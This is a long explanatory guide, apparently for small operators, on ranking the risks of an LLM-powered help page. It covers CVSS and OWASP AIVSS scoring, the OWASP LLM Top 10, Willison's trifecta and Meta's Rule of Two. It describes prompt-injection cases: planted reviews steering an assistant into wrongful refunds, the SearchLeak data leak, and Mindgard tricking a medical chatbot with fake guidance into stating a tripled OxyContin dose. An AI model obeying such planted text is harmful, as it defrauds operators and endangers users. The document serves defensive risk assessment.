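A rant about sofas would score zero on the first measure because it gives an attacker no new ability. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but says ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with it. The scale is therefore of little use to a shop that mainly worries about embarrassing screenshots of its chatbot.

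The size of a bounty is also a poor guide to the shop's losses. Under its earlier rules, Google considered how many users were at risk, and a furniture shop usually has far fewer customers than Gemini has users. The size of a reward also partly reflects what it takes to interest skilled researchers. Google pays a third more for a changed account than for stolen data in its flagship products, but the harm isn't necessarily a third greater.

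A small company may not have the resources to run its own bug bounty, because someone has to read every submission. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate submissions as in 2023, and submissions that are three times as long on average, because people now use AI agents to find flaws and write them up.

### How CVSS scores a flaw

Most security teams grade software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The current version, 4.0, dates from November 2023. SC Magazine's *CVSS 4.0 keys-in on threat intelligence metrics and OT, ICS and IoT* describes it as the standard for measuring technical severity.

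Part of the score depends on how hard the attack is. The assessor records whether the attacker can work over the internet, needs an account, needs special conditions or needs a victim to do something. The rest depends on three kinds of damage:

- confidentiality, the loss of control over who can read information
- integrity, the loss of trust that information is correct and unaltered
- availability, the loss of access to the system or its data

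The assessor rates each kind of harm as none, low or high, first for the system that contains the flaw and then for any other systems the attack affects. A calculator turns these choices into a score. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

These bands don't always match a company's own ratings. SearchLeak's 6.5, for example, is only Medium under CVSS.

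If all six damage ratings are "none", the score is 0.0 however easy the attack is. The rant reveals no private information, alters no stored data and leaves the page working, so it scores 0.0. In *Beyond CVSS*, Barlow (2026) makes the same argument about a model that produces hateful language on demand. CVSS does not measure the resulting harm to the brand.

Barlow contrasts this with a customer-service chatbot that an attacker tricks into revealing somebody else's order. That is a loss of confidentiality, which CVSS can score in the usual way. The distinction matters for Version B because one conversation could produce both an insult and a leak, and CVSS would score only the leak.

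Damage to integrity is a better description of a planted review that corrupts the answers other customers receive than of the rant. An assessor could argue that the rant also qualifies because the visitor changed the assistant's output, but the visitor requested the change and nobody else relies on the result.

An organisation can adjust a CVSS score for its own circumstances, for example by giving more weight to confidentiality. Barlow points out that these adjustments still concern technical damage, so they cannot account for embarrassment. They also require extra data, and Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys told SC Magazine that organisations without the staff to supply it will use the supplier's scores. A small shop will probably be one of these organisations.

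### What AIVSS adds

Since 2026, OWASP has based its Top 10 partly on incident data (Help Net Security, *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, 2026). The list ranks broad kinds of risk but doesn't score individual flaws. OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to score flaws in agents, which are systems that use a model to plan and act. Version 0.8 is dated 19 March 2026 (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026).

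AIVSS starts from the CVSS score and adds points for features that could make the damage worse. In OWASP's example, a flaw that exposes a database is worse in an agent that can read the data, understand it and email it to a competitor than in a program that only prints reports.

The assessor rates ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1, and adds them up to get *F*. If *C* is the CVSS score, the added points are

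(10 − *C*) × *F*/10 × *T*.

The first term is the difference between the flaw's existing score and the maximum of 10, so a flaw that already scores 9 can gain at most one point. *T* is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default, because anyone can copy an attack written in ordinary language.

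Finally, the assessor multiplies the total by 1.00 if the defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

Suppose a logged-in customer persuades Version B's assistant to refund a sofa that the shop's conditions don't cover, and no other code checks the refund. The attack works over the internet, is simple, and needs only an ordinary account. It exposes no data and leaves the system running, but it creates a false refund, which counts as a low loss of integrity. The CVSS score is 5.3, which is rated Medium.

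The table shows one reasonable set of AIVSS ratings for this refund and for the rant.

| Feature | Rant in Version A | Refund in Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without human approval | 0 | 1 |
| Has powerful tools | 0 | 0.5 |
| Takes its instructions in ordinary language | 0.5 | 1 |
| Uses signals from its surroundings to decide | 0 | 0 |
| Responds differently to identical inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
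| Makes decisions that are hard to trace | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keeps a memory | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Changes its identity or permissions | 0 | 0 |
| Works with other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Alters its own instructions, tools or code | 0 | 0 |
| Total (*F*) | 2.0 | 4.0 |

With no defences, the refund gets

5.3 + (10 − 5.3) × 0.4 × 0.97 = 7.1,

which is High. The rant gets

0 + (10 − 0) × 0.2 × 0.97 = 1.9,

which is Low.

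The shop can see from the refund result that much of the danger comes from letting the assistant issue refunds unsupervised. When the added points are large, OWASP advises restricting what the agent can do as well as repairing the underlying flaw. For the shop, that could mean having staff approve each refund.

The rant's score of 1.9 is harder to justify, because all of it comes from the assistant's features and none from the harm. The same rant from an agent with a feature total of 6.5 would score 6.3, close to the top of Medium, even though it does no damage by CVSS's measure. OWASP may not intend the formula for events with a CVSS score of zero, but an operator could easily use it on one.

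In a similar example, one of OWASP's own, an attacker gradually steers an assistant with a long memory until it gives inaccurate results. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the AIVSS score 7.1, the same as for the wrongful refund. The CVSS score is low partly because the attacker's side of the conversation was counted as "user interaction". Under CVSS, that term normally means action by somebody other than the attacker, so the flaw should start from a higher score.

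The scores also depend heavily on the assessor. In the refund example, an assessor who considered small refunds non-critical would rate the first feature 0.5 instead of 1, which would lower the score from 7.1 to 6.9 and the band from High to Medium. OWASP advises users to ignore differences within a band but to act on those that cross a boundary, so a half-point difference in one rating could determine whether the shop acts. OWASP is also developing a decision tree to use alongside the scores.

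OWASP never lets the multiplier for defences fall below 0.67, a provisional figure, because it holds that no defence can remove all the risk from an agent. At 0.67, the refund still scores 4.8. A minimum makes sense for a filter that an attacker might evade, but much less sense for a rule in the shop's own code that blocks every such refund.

### Severity on the shop's own terms

Neither system takes the price of the sofa into account, so a wrongful refund of £20 gets the same scores as one of £2,000, though the shop is unlikely to consider them equally serious.

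Barlow recommends that each company rate harmful content on a separate scale, based on the type of harm, the audience, the exposure and the company's own worst case. Hateful language in an advertisement for a children's book, for example, is much worse than the same words on an internal page. Barlow writes for Intigriti, a bug bounty company that sells help with designing such scales, but companies can follow the advice without buying that help. Barlow also advises judging a jailbreak by its result instead of its cleverness, since a crude one can do as much harm as a sophisticated one.

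The furniture shop could write its scale in an afternoon. A false statement that a bunk bed is safe for toddlers might go at the top, a wrong returns period in the middle, and a rant that one visitor requested near the bottom, although CVSS would score all three 0.0.

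## The arguments for putting one threat first

The furniture shop can use a severity scale to rate how bad each failure would be, but not to decide where to start. The best-known general answer is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, which has ranked prompt injection first in all three editions. There are also serious arguments for starting with bad content or cost, and for giving up on a single list.

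### OWASP's three lists

OWASP published its first list of risks in 2023 and revised it for 2025 and 2026. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security firm Citadelo (2026), compares the 2025 and 2026 editions. The table also includes the 2023 edition, which used different names for some of the risks.

| Risk on the 2026 list | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure (leaked data) | 6 | 2 | 2 |
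| Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or independence than the job needs) | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (cost exhaustion and outages) | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in document search) | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling (unsafe display and similar flaws) | 2 | 5 | 10 |

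Strategize Your Career's *AI Security* describes misinformation as new in 2025, but the 2023 list had a similar entry called overreliance, which meant trusting a model's output too much. Offensive answers and off-topic use have never had their own entries.

A risk can fall down the list without becoming smaller. Improper output handling has dropped from second place to tenth, though a script that runs in a chat window does as much damage as it did in 2023. Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, told the security company ReversingLabs that the latest drop happened because all the risks above it became more urgent.

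The first two editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgment. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Automated classifiers found that 6,639 (86%) contained enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for 75% of the result and the incidents for 25%. According to Help Net Security, the project's leaders explained that one noisy year of data should not overturn practitioners' judgment.

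Two risks ranked very differently in the practitioner vote and the incident record. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but Invicti reports that it would have fallen outside the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record.

### Whether the weights give the published order

The obvious way to combine the two sources is to average each risk's places:

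combined place = 0.75 × place in the vote + 0.25 × place by incidents.

Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents, so its result is at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

Invicti describes leaked data as the one entry on which the vote and the incidents fully agree. If leaked data ranked second on both, its combined result would be 2, much better than injection's. Even third place on both would put it ahead of injection. Yet OWASP ranked injection first and leaked data second.

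Injection is the entry that doesn't fit this formula. If misinformation came ninth in the vote and first by incidents, the formula gives 7, which matches its seventh place in OWASP's ranking.

The published accounts of the method give the weights but not the values OWASP applied them to. It may have averaged scores instead of ranks. Suppose the vote and the incidents each give every risk a score from 0 to 100. If injection gets 100 from the vote and 0 from the incidents, its combined score is 75. If leaked data gets 60 and 80, its combined score is 65, and injection stays first. With these weights, injection ranks above another risk whenever its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the incidents. If OWASP did average scores, the published order would mean that practitioners put injection far ahead of everything else.

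OWASP may also have sorted the risks into tiers. Help Net Security and ReversingLabs both report that a quarter of the weight was enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the incidents differed widely. They also differed widely on injection, but it did not move.

The remaining possibility is that the list's editors made the final decision. Invicti says injection kept its place mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the low incident count, whereas ReversingLabs reports that the weighting determined every final ranking. If the formula put injection first, its rank shows how strongly practitioners feel about it, but if the editors kept it there, its rank depends on whether their explanation for the low count is right.

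### Prompt injection first, because nobody can fix it

The argument for OWASP's choice has four steps:

1. A model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, so anyone whose text reaches the prompt may be able to redirect it.
2. Defences make success less likely but never impossible.
3. Few successful attacks appear in public records because organisations work hard to prevent them.
4. The danger is therefore greater than the records suggest, and injection deserves first place.

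The evidence for the first two steps is strong. The argument depends mostly on the third, which OWASP calls the "defense effect", because it is the reason for setting the incident record aside. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's reasoning: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

Precautions do sometimes keep the number of incidents low. A shop that locks its doors at night has few burglaries, and that is no reason to stop locking them. But a shop on a street without burglars also has few burglaries, so a low count alone doesn't show that precautions are working. OWASP would presumably have treated thousands of recorded injections as evidence for first place too. If a high count and a low count would both be used to justify the same ranking, the ranking needs other evidence.

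Researchers could test whether prevention explains the low count by studying sites without defences. Kaya and colleagues found about 8,000 sites whose chatbots accepted a forged conversation history. If the explanation is right, sites like these should suffer many more successful injections than well-defended sites with similar traffic and tools. If they don't, it is wrong, at least for help pages. Researchers would have to examine the sites' logs, because an operator that neglects its chatbot is unlikely to report an attack on it.

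If many people attack and defences stop them, guardrail logs should contain many serious attempts. Khodayari and colleagues' search of the open web is mild evidence against widespread attacks, since it found only 220 injections that users had planted in comments and similar content. However, the search did not cover what people type into chat windows.

The furniture shop could run its own test with a copy of Version B that has invented customers, a fake refund tool and no protection against injection. Several months without a serious injection attempt would suggest that attackers take little interest in such pages, while dozens of attempts would support OWASP's ranking.

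New kinds of attack may provide a further test. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as a mostly undefended route of attack. If attackers can use these routes and successful attacks remain rare, prevention cannot be the reason they are rare.

The defence effect is also hard to reconcile with another claim from the project. Its founder, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If he is right, something other than detection must be keeping the count low. It could be limits on what a misled model can do, or attackers may have easier ways to make money.

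Misclassified incidents may explain part of the gap. The SearchLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot began with an injected prompt, but Microsoft described it in its notice as an information disclosure vulnerability. A classifier that followed the notice would count it as leaked data. If this happens often, injection causes more harm than the incident record suggests, as OWASP believes, but the reason is unrelated to defence.

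Even if all of OWASP's premises are true, the lack of a complete fix doesn't make injection the most important threat, because models will also go on giving false answers. It does affect what an operator should do. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, summarises Wilson's advice to limit what a misled model can do, which resembles David C's. That is the subject of OWASP's third entry, excessive agency, so an operator who accepts the case for putting injection first will end up working mostly on that entry instead.

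Larry Maccherone, who runs the software company Lumenize, rejects that advice as well. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own weaknesses, and that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it anew each time. He would focus on detecting failures quickly and learning from them. His approach may suit a system that maintains software, but a help page does not need to repair itself. Its conversations vary, but a refund is always the same kind of action, so the shop's code can check the order number and the amount whatever the model wrote beforehand.

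The vote is probably biased, because security practitioners see the problems that security teams handle, while an error such as a wrong returns period usually goes to customer service. Some of the people involved also have a commercial interest in the result. Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company, and OWASP (2026) lists several sellers of AI security products among the project's sponsors. These companies benefit from a threat that needs permanent defence. This is a reason to want evidence from outside the profession, but it doesn't show that the voters were wrong, since the people who know most about a threat often work for companies that sell protection against it.

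### Bad content first, because it happens most

The rival argument starts from the record of incidents, where misinformation ranks near the top. Misinformation requires no attacker, so any conversation can produce it. Harm that occurs every month can easily add up to more than the harm from an attack that may never happen. The argument concludes that an operator should deal with false answers before hackers.

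OWASP's sources only partly support the claim about frequency. A vulnerability database mostly contains flaws reported in named products, whether or not anyone exploited them. SearchLeak has an entry, for example, although Microsoft had no record of an attacker using it. A database of AI harm contains events in which something went wrong, and such collections often draw on news reports, like the one that Stanley and Lettie used. Misinformation has no category in the standard catalogue of software flaws, so most of its incidents probably came from the harm database.

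Combining the two kinds of record makes the ranking depend on how many of each OWASP collected. In an invented example, misinformation accounts for 1% of the vulnerability records and 60% of the harm records, while leaked data accounts for 15% and 10%. Misinformation would rank higher if OWASP had collected equal numbers of each, but leaked data would rank higher if it had collected ten times as many vulnerability records as harm records.

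| Records collected | Misinformation | Leaked data |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 vulnerabilities and 1,000 harms | 650 | 850 |
| 3,000 vulnerabilities and 3,000 harms | 1,830 | 750 |

Misinformation moves from second to first although the world has not changed at all.

Other distortions affect particular threats. Journalists like to report on chatbots that swear at customers, but they seldom hear about false answers, which customers often don't notice. People whose API keys are stolen complain on developer forums, which OWASP doesn't list among its sources. The 1,075 incidents that the classifiers could not sort may also differ from the rest, because a company that wants to reveal as little as possible about an attack will publish a vague description.

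Report counts also don't measure how often a threat occurs per conversation. If misinformation appears in 1,000 reports and injection in 50, an operator still needs to know how many conversations produced them and how much harm each incident did. Accidental errors can happen on every page with a language model, while attackers need a page worth attacking. Misinformation reports will therefore outnumber injection reports, even if injection is the greater threat to a page with a refund tool.

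The furniture shop can make the comparison with its own figures. In the earlier example, wrong answers caused two losses a month. If each costs the shop £40, the total is £80 a month, or £4,800 over five years. One successful injection every five years is worse on average only if it costs more than £4,800. Version A has little that an attacker could take, so wrong answers probably come first. On Version B, one batch of fraudulent refunds could cost more than that.

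Supporters of the security view reasonably reply that attackers adapt. An attacker who finds one refund trick may use it every day and then look for another, whereas a mistake about mattresses won't change in response when the shop corrects its returns policy. How often something has happened is therefore a better guide to future accidents than to future attacks. But this also makes false answers a sensible place to begin, because the shop can measure them now and see whether a correction worked.

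OWASP gives a reason for taking misinformation more seriously, but it hardly applies to Version A, where a person always reads the answer before anything happens. Its leaders emphasise that a model's output now triggers tools, writes code and authorises actions, so a wrong answer can lead to a wrong action without anyone reading it. In Invicti's example, an assistant reports an imaginary software flaw and an engineer loses three hours to it. A person using Version A may still rely on a wrong answer, as Jake Moffatt did with one from Air Canada's chatbot.

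The label "bad content" is also broader than the evidence supports. OWASP's entry concerns false or misleading output. The high incident count is a reason to check that an application states the returns policy correctly, but it doesn't justify spending the same amount on preventing rude output.

Patel observes that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the incidents measure what has caused harm. An average of the two has no obvious meaning for an operator. The disagreement between them is more useful, because a risk that appears often in the incident record but seldom in people's plans may have no one in charge of it.

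### Cost first, because a cap is cheap

A person who wants to start with cost can concede that leaked records and false answers do more harm, and argue from the price of the defence:

1. Without limits, a single script can run up a very large bill in a day.
2. An operator can set a spending ceiling and a limit on each request in about an hour.
3. The same limits work against attackers, heavy users and faulty software.
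4. A cheap job with a large benefit should come before expensive ones.

The conclusion about which threat to deal with first doesn't imply that cost matters most, though people who argue about the order often confuse the two claims.

Suppose the shop has one developer, who works 168 hours a month. Setting the limits takes 1 hour and prevents an average loss of £100 a month. A proper check on refunds takes 20 hours and prevents £500 a month. If the developer sets the limits first, the refund check starts an hour late, which costs

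£500 × 1/168 ≈ £3.

If the refund check comes first, the limits wait 20 hours, which costs

£100 × 20/168 ≈ £12.

The limits should come first even though wrongful refunds matter five times as much. Work on the limits brings a monthly benefit of £100 for each hour spent, compared with £25 for work on refunds. In general, the shop can divide each job's monthly benefit by the hours it takes and start with the job that has the highest result.

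Putting cost first works only if the developer also does the work on refunds. If the shop has only 20 hours in total, it should spend them on refunds. Putting cost first does harm when an operator sets a cap, feels safe and stops.

The second premise also needs qualifying. A ceiling can shut off the assistant for honest customers, so the shop still bears part of the loss as an outage. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that limiting how many requests the chat window accepts is no longer enough, since one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. He recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on steps and tool calls, time limits, and automatic cut-offs. Adding all of these to Version B would take far more than an hour, but the shop can set a crude ceiling today and build the rest later.

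Some threats other than cost also have defences that take little work. Encoding the model's output before the page displays it may take an afternoon and removes the main route for malicious scripts, yet improper output handling, the threat it addresses, is last on OWASP's list. Moving a password out of the system prompt takes minutes. By the reasoning in the fourth premise, both jobs should be done early.

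OWASP bases its ranking on practitioners' votes about which risks matter most and on incidents that show what went wrong, but neither measures how long a defence takes to build. Unbounded consumption rose four places to sixth in 2026 because practitioners now take it more seriously. That may be a fair judgment of its importance, but it does not help the shop decide whether to set a spending limit this afternoon.

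### Causes and effects on one list

The last argument is against ranking these threats in a single list. Prompt injection is a way of causing harm, while leaked data, false answers and large bills are harms it can cause. A list that ranks both therefore counts some of the same damage twice.

A diagram in OWASP's own document supports the distinction. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes it as three rings, which sort the ten risks as follows, with their places on the list in brackets:

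- **Entry points:** prompt injection (1), supply chain (4), data and model poisoning (5)
- **Amplifiers:** excessive agency (3), hidden context exposure (8), vector and embedding weaknesses (9), improper output handling (10)
- **Impacts:** sensitive information disclosure (2), unbounded consumption (6), misinformation (7)

The top three risks include one from each ring, and a single attack can involve all three. A column by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), quotes an example from OWASP's entry on injection. An attacker plants text in a support ticket or feedback form. A model with more access than the attacker reads and follows the text, and the contents of a database leak. The planted text is an injection, the model's wide access is excessive agency, and the leak is disclosure.

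Suppose the furniture shop and similar businesses record ten incidents in a year. In four, planted text makes a model misuse a tool and reveal customers' records. In three, the server fetches the wrong customer's record without any attack. In the other three, a customer acts on a false answer. The totals depend on the rule for sorting them:

| Rule | Disclosure | Injection | Excessive agency | Misinformation |
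|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every label that applies | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Count only the starting point | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Count only the final harm | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The first rule produces 18 entries from ten incidents. Injection ranks first under the second rule and does not appear under the third. ReversingLabs describes how OWASP's classifiers sorted the incidents but does not say which rule they followed. If they used the third, which sorts incidents by their final harm, injection would have dropped out of the top ten even if nobody had defended against it.

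Counting the same incidents under two defenses can also distort a budget. A perfect injection detector would have prevented four of the ten incidents, and a perfect limit on access to customer records would have prevented seven. Adding these figures gives eleven, but the two defenses together would have prevented only seven, because those seven include the four that the detector would have prevented.

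Hidden context exposure also overlaps with other threats, though less obviously. Invicti explains that OWASP treats it mainly as something that makes other attacks worse, and rates its severity from informational to critical, depending on what it leads to.

The rings don't separate the risks perfectly either. Eric (2026) notes in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that the diagram has dashed outlines around all four amplifiers because they can belong to more than one ring. For instance, an attack through excessive agency can start with a tool that an attacker has already taken over. Misinformation can also be a starting point if one model's false answer becomes an instruction to another.

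A defender of the list can reply that it exists to make developers aware of dangers, and that mixing weaknesses with harms helps it do this well. A list of harms alone would not show that one weakness leads to several of them. A developer who read only about leaked data, false answers and large bills might build three separate defences and never learn that a planted review could cause all three problems.

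That reply is convincing within its limits, but it implies that the list is a poor guide to spending. OWASP also divides the threats between two lists, which makes a single ranking harder to use. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers models that work as components of an application, and a separate list, first published in December 2025, covers agents that act. Version B answers questions and issues refunds, so both lists apply to it, and neither ranks the two sets of threats together.

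The argument still proves less than its supporters sometimes claim, because it only counts against ranking causes and effects together. An operator could instead rank complete sequences, such as "a planted review leads to a wrongful refund" and "an outdated policy leads to a false answer". If each incident belongs to exactly one sequence, no incident is counted twice, and the operator can estimate how often each sequence happens and what it costs. Such a list takes more work and applies only to pages with the same tools.

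Eric draws a similar lesson from the diagram, in which attacks move inwards and defences push outwards from the centre. There is no standard answer to which of the ten to fix first, because an operator must first decide which impact it most needs to avoid. The three impacts at the centre are leaked data, false answers and excessive model bills. For Version B, the shop would have to add fraudulent refunds before deciding what to protect first.

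## How the order changes with the deployment

Six facts about a page largely determine which threats its operator should deal with first.

| If... | These threats move up |
|---|---|
| The model can reach private records or tools that spend money | Prompt injection, leaked data |
| The model reads text that strangers wrote | Indirect injection, unsafe display |
| People other than the visitor see the output | Unsafe display, false and offensive answers |
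| Anyone can use the page without logging in | Cost exhaustion, off-topic use |
| Visitors rely on the answers for their health, money or legal rights | False answers |
| The operator could not pay one very large bill | Cost exhaustion |

Requiring a login lets the server limit each person's use and fetch only that person's records, but it also gives an attacker's script an account to take over. A shop that asks visitors to log in can therefore worry less about heavy use running up its bill, but should be more careful about how it displays answers.

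The facts about a deployment can also change without anyone noticing, for example if a colleague turns on a plugin option that feeds customer reviews to Version A of the furniture shop's page.

### Two tests of what a model can reach and read

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one system:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
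- a way to communicate externally

When all three are present, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content that makes the model fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. Willison lists 17 cases in real products and says the companies usually fixed them by blocking the channel that sent the data out. On a help page, that mostly means not loading images from URLs the model wrote.

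Version A passes this test because it has no private data. Version B fails, since it has order records, strangers' reviews and a chat window that may load images. But the test covers only data theft. A planted review that makes Version B refund a stranger's sofa costs the shop money without sending any data to the attacker.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea to cover such actions. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

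- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives spam with instructions to forward private messages to an attacker. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, B by keeping it away from real private data, or C by having a person check any message to a recipient who isn't trusted before the assistant sends it.

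Willison liked the rule but objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much, such as those in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

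Suppose the shop's assistant reads reviews and posts public replies to them. A malicious reply could harm everyone who opens the product page, so on Ayzenberg's reading the page is arguably a sensitive system and the assistant has all three properties. If B covered only private data, the assistant would have just A and C, because it has no private data. An operator therefore has to decide what counts as B before applying the rule.

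Version B clearly has all three. Splitting the work between two model calls keeps reviews away from the refund tool, but the call that handles orders still reads the visitor's messages. A visitor who wants an undeserved refund is no more trustworthy than a hostile reviewer. Meta's examples mostly concern agents that serve their users, where the danger comes from other people's text. On a public help page, the visitor may be the attacker, so the shop's own code should check every refund. This fits Meta's alternative to human approval, "another reliable means of validation".

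Both tests give yes-or-no results, so they can show that Version B needs more protection, but they cannot show whether a fraudulent refund is a higher priority than a wrong answer about the returns period. Meta also warns that its rule does not cover false answers, an agent's ordinary mistakes or users who approve an action without reading the warning.

### Expected monthly loss

The shop can compare all its threats by estimating what each costs in an average month. For a rare event, this is the chance that it happens in a month multiplied by the loss. For a frequent one, it is the number of times it happens in a month multiplied by the loss from each. The figures below are invented.

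| Threat | Calculation | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection that reaches data or actions | 1% × $500,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| An answer that attracts bad publicity | 2% × $50,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Wrong answers that the shop honours | 20 × $40 | $800 | $800 |
| Cost attack on a page without caps | 1% × $36,000 | $360 | $360 |
| Off-topic use | 1,000 × $0.009 | $9 | $9 |

The $500,000 represents a large batch of fraudulent refunds and the theft of customers' records. The $36,000 is roughly the cost of one day of hostile requests from a script.

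Version A has no records or tools for an attacker to reach, so its loss from injection is $0 however often people try. An injection can still produce an embarrassing answer, but the table lists that loss under publicity so that it isn't counted twice.

In Version B, injection is the first threat to deal with. A 1% monthly chance of a successful attack means about one every eight years, but the average cost of injection is still more than twice that of all the other threats combined.

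### What changes if an estimate is wrong

The probabilities are the weakest part of this calculation. If the chance of a serious injection is 1% a month, the shop has an 89% chance of avoiding one for a year (0.99^12), so a year without one is little help in telling whether the true figure is 1% or 0.1%.

The next table changes one chance or frequency at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Threat | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
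|---|---|---|
| Injection (Version B only) | $500, falls from first to third | $50,000, stays first |
| Bad publicity | $100, falls to third in A and fourth in B | $10,000, first in both |
| Wrong answers | $80, falls to third in A and fourth in B | $8,000, first in both |
| Cost attack | $36, no change | $3,600, first in A and second in B |
| Off-topic use | $0.90, no change | $90, no change |

Off-topic use stays last even if the shop has underestimated it tenfold, so a better estimate isn't worth the time. Injection stays first in Version B as long as its monthly chance is above 0.2%, or about once in 42 years. The shop only needs to judge whether the chance is higher than that.

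The order for Version A is much less certain. With the earlier, lower guesses of £75 a month for bad publicity and two wrong answers costing £40 each, an uncapped cost attack would come first. The shop can improve its estimate of wrong answers by checking a sample of its logs, but it has no comparable way to measure the chance of bad publicity.

### When the average misleads

A hobbyist who sells restored chairs has $500 in the bank and runs a page like Version A without any caps. Few people know the page exists, so the chance of a cost attack might be only 0.1% a month, which makes the expected loss $36 a month. Wrong answers cost $40 a month, $20 in compensation to each of two customers.

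The hobbyist has to set a spending limit first, even though wrong answers have the highest expected loss, because a hobbyist can afford $40 every month but could never pay $36,000. A limit of $50 a month, enforced by the provider, reduces the worst possible bill to about $50. The three developers in Mexico whose key was stolen and used were in much the same position. A large retailer could pay such a bill without much trouble and might reasonably correct its returns answers first.

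An operator should therefore first limit any single loss that it could not survive, then rank the remaining threats by their average cost.

The calculation also omits losses to anyone but the operator. If a wrong answer costs a visitor $400 and the visitor never complains, the operator's expected loss is zero. This omission matters most on pages where visitors act on medical, legal or financial information.

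### The order for five other kinds of page

The following orders assume that the operator has already set a spending limit.

| Page | First | Next | Can usually wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government or health advice | False answers | Leaked personal details, then offensive answers | Off-topic use |
| Bank | Injections and scripts that reach accounts | Missed disputes and wrong answers, then exposed chat logs | Off-topic use |
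| Children's service | Harmful or manipulative answers | Exposed conversations, then off-topic use | Slightly higher model bills |
| Internal staff tool | Indirect injection | Records shown to the wrong staff, then wrong answers | Bad publicity, off-topic use |
| Page that publishes model output to everyone | Unsafe display | False and offensive text | Off-topic use |

### Government and health advice

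Visitors have good reason to believe a government website, and they may break the law if it misleads them. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that New York City's chatbot told businesses they could refuse cash, although the city had banned this in 2020. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

The British team behind GOV.UK Chat expected harmful answers to reach only people who tried to force them, but New York's chatbot gave bad advice to people asking ordinary questions. Kevin Kim, the city commissioner for small businesses, had told a panel that a mistake like Air Canada's "can't happen to government". His reason, quoted in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024), was that the city could not risk losing people's trust even once. A government page should therefore use approved replies for questions about legal duties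 and benefits before it puts much effort into stopping users from prompting it to write rude poems.

On a health page, false answers are also the first threat to deal with, but the danger depends heavily on what the model can access. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the security firm Mindgard tested the public chatbot of Doctronic, an online medical care company. Mindgard got the chatbot to give the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin as 30 milligrams every 12 hours, three times the usual dose for most adults.

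According to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026), the chatbot revealed that its knowledge ended in June 2024, so the researchers invented later guidance from a nonexistent medical authority. The chatbot had no way to check the guidance and accepted it.

The test attracted attention because Doctronic also runs a pilot in Utah in which an AI system renews prescriptions without a doctor's direct sign-off. According to the company, that system differs from the public chatbot in several ways:

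- It can only renew a drug that the patient already takes on prescription.
- The drug must be on a list of 190, which excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin.
- Separate software checks the dose against outside clinical databases.
- Unusual behaviour goes to a human doctor.

Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's chief executives, argued that unsafe text "doesn't authorize a prescription". If the company's description of the Utah system is accurate, he is right about that system, because a conversation cannot change the list or the dose. Mindgard tested only the public chatbot and could not confirm or refute the description. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Doctronic sells the service and Mindgard sells security testing.

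The text can still do harm without authorising anything. Axios notes that a malicious user could influence medical summaries, and outside Utah a doctor reviews prescriptions before approving them. A false summary could mislead that doctor. The danger would be greater if a chatbot retrieved fake guidance from a website, because honest patients would receive the wrong dose. A health page therefore needs to control its medical sources as well as its tools.

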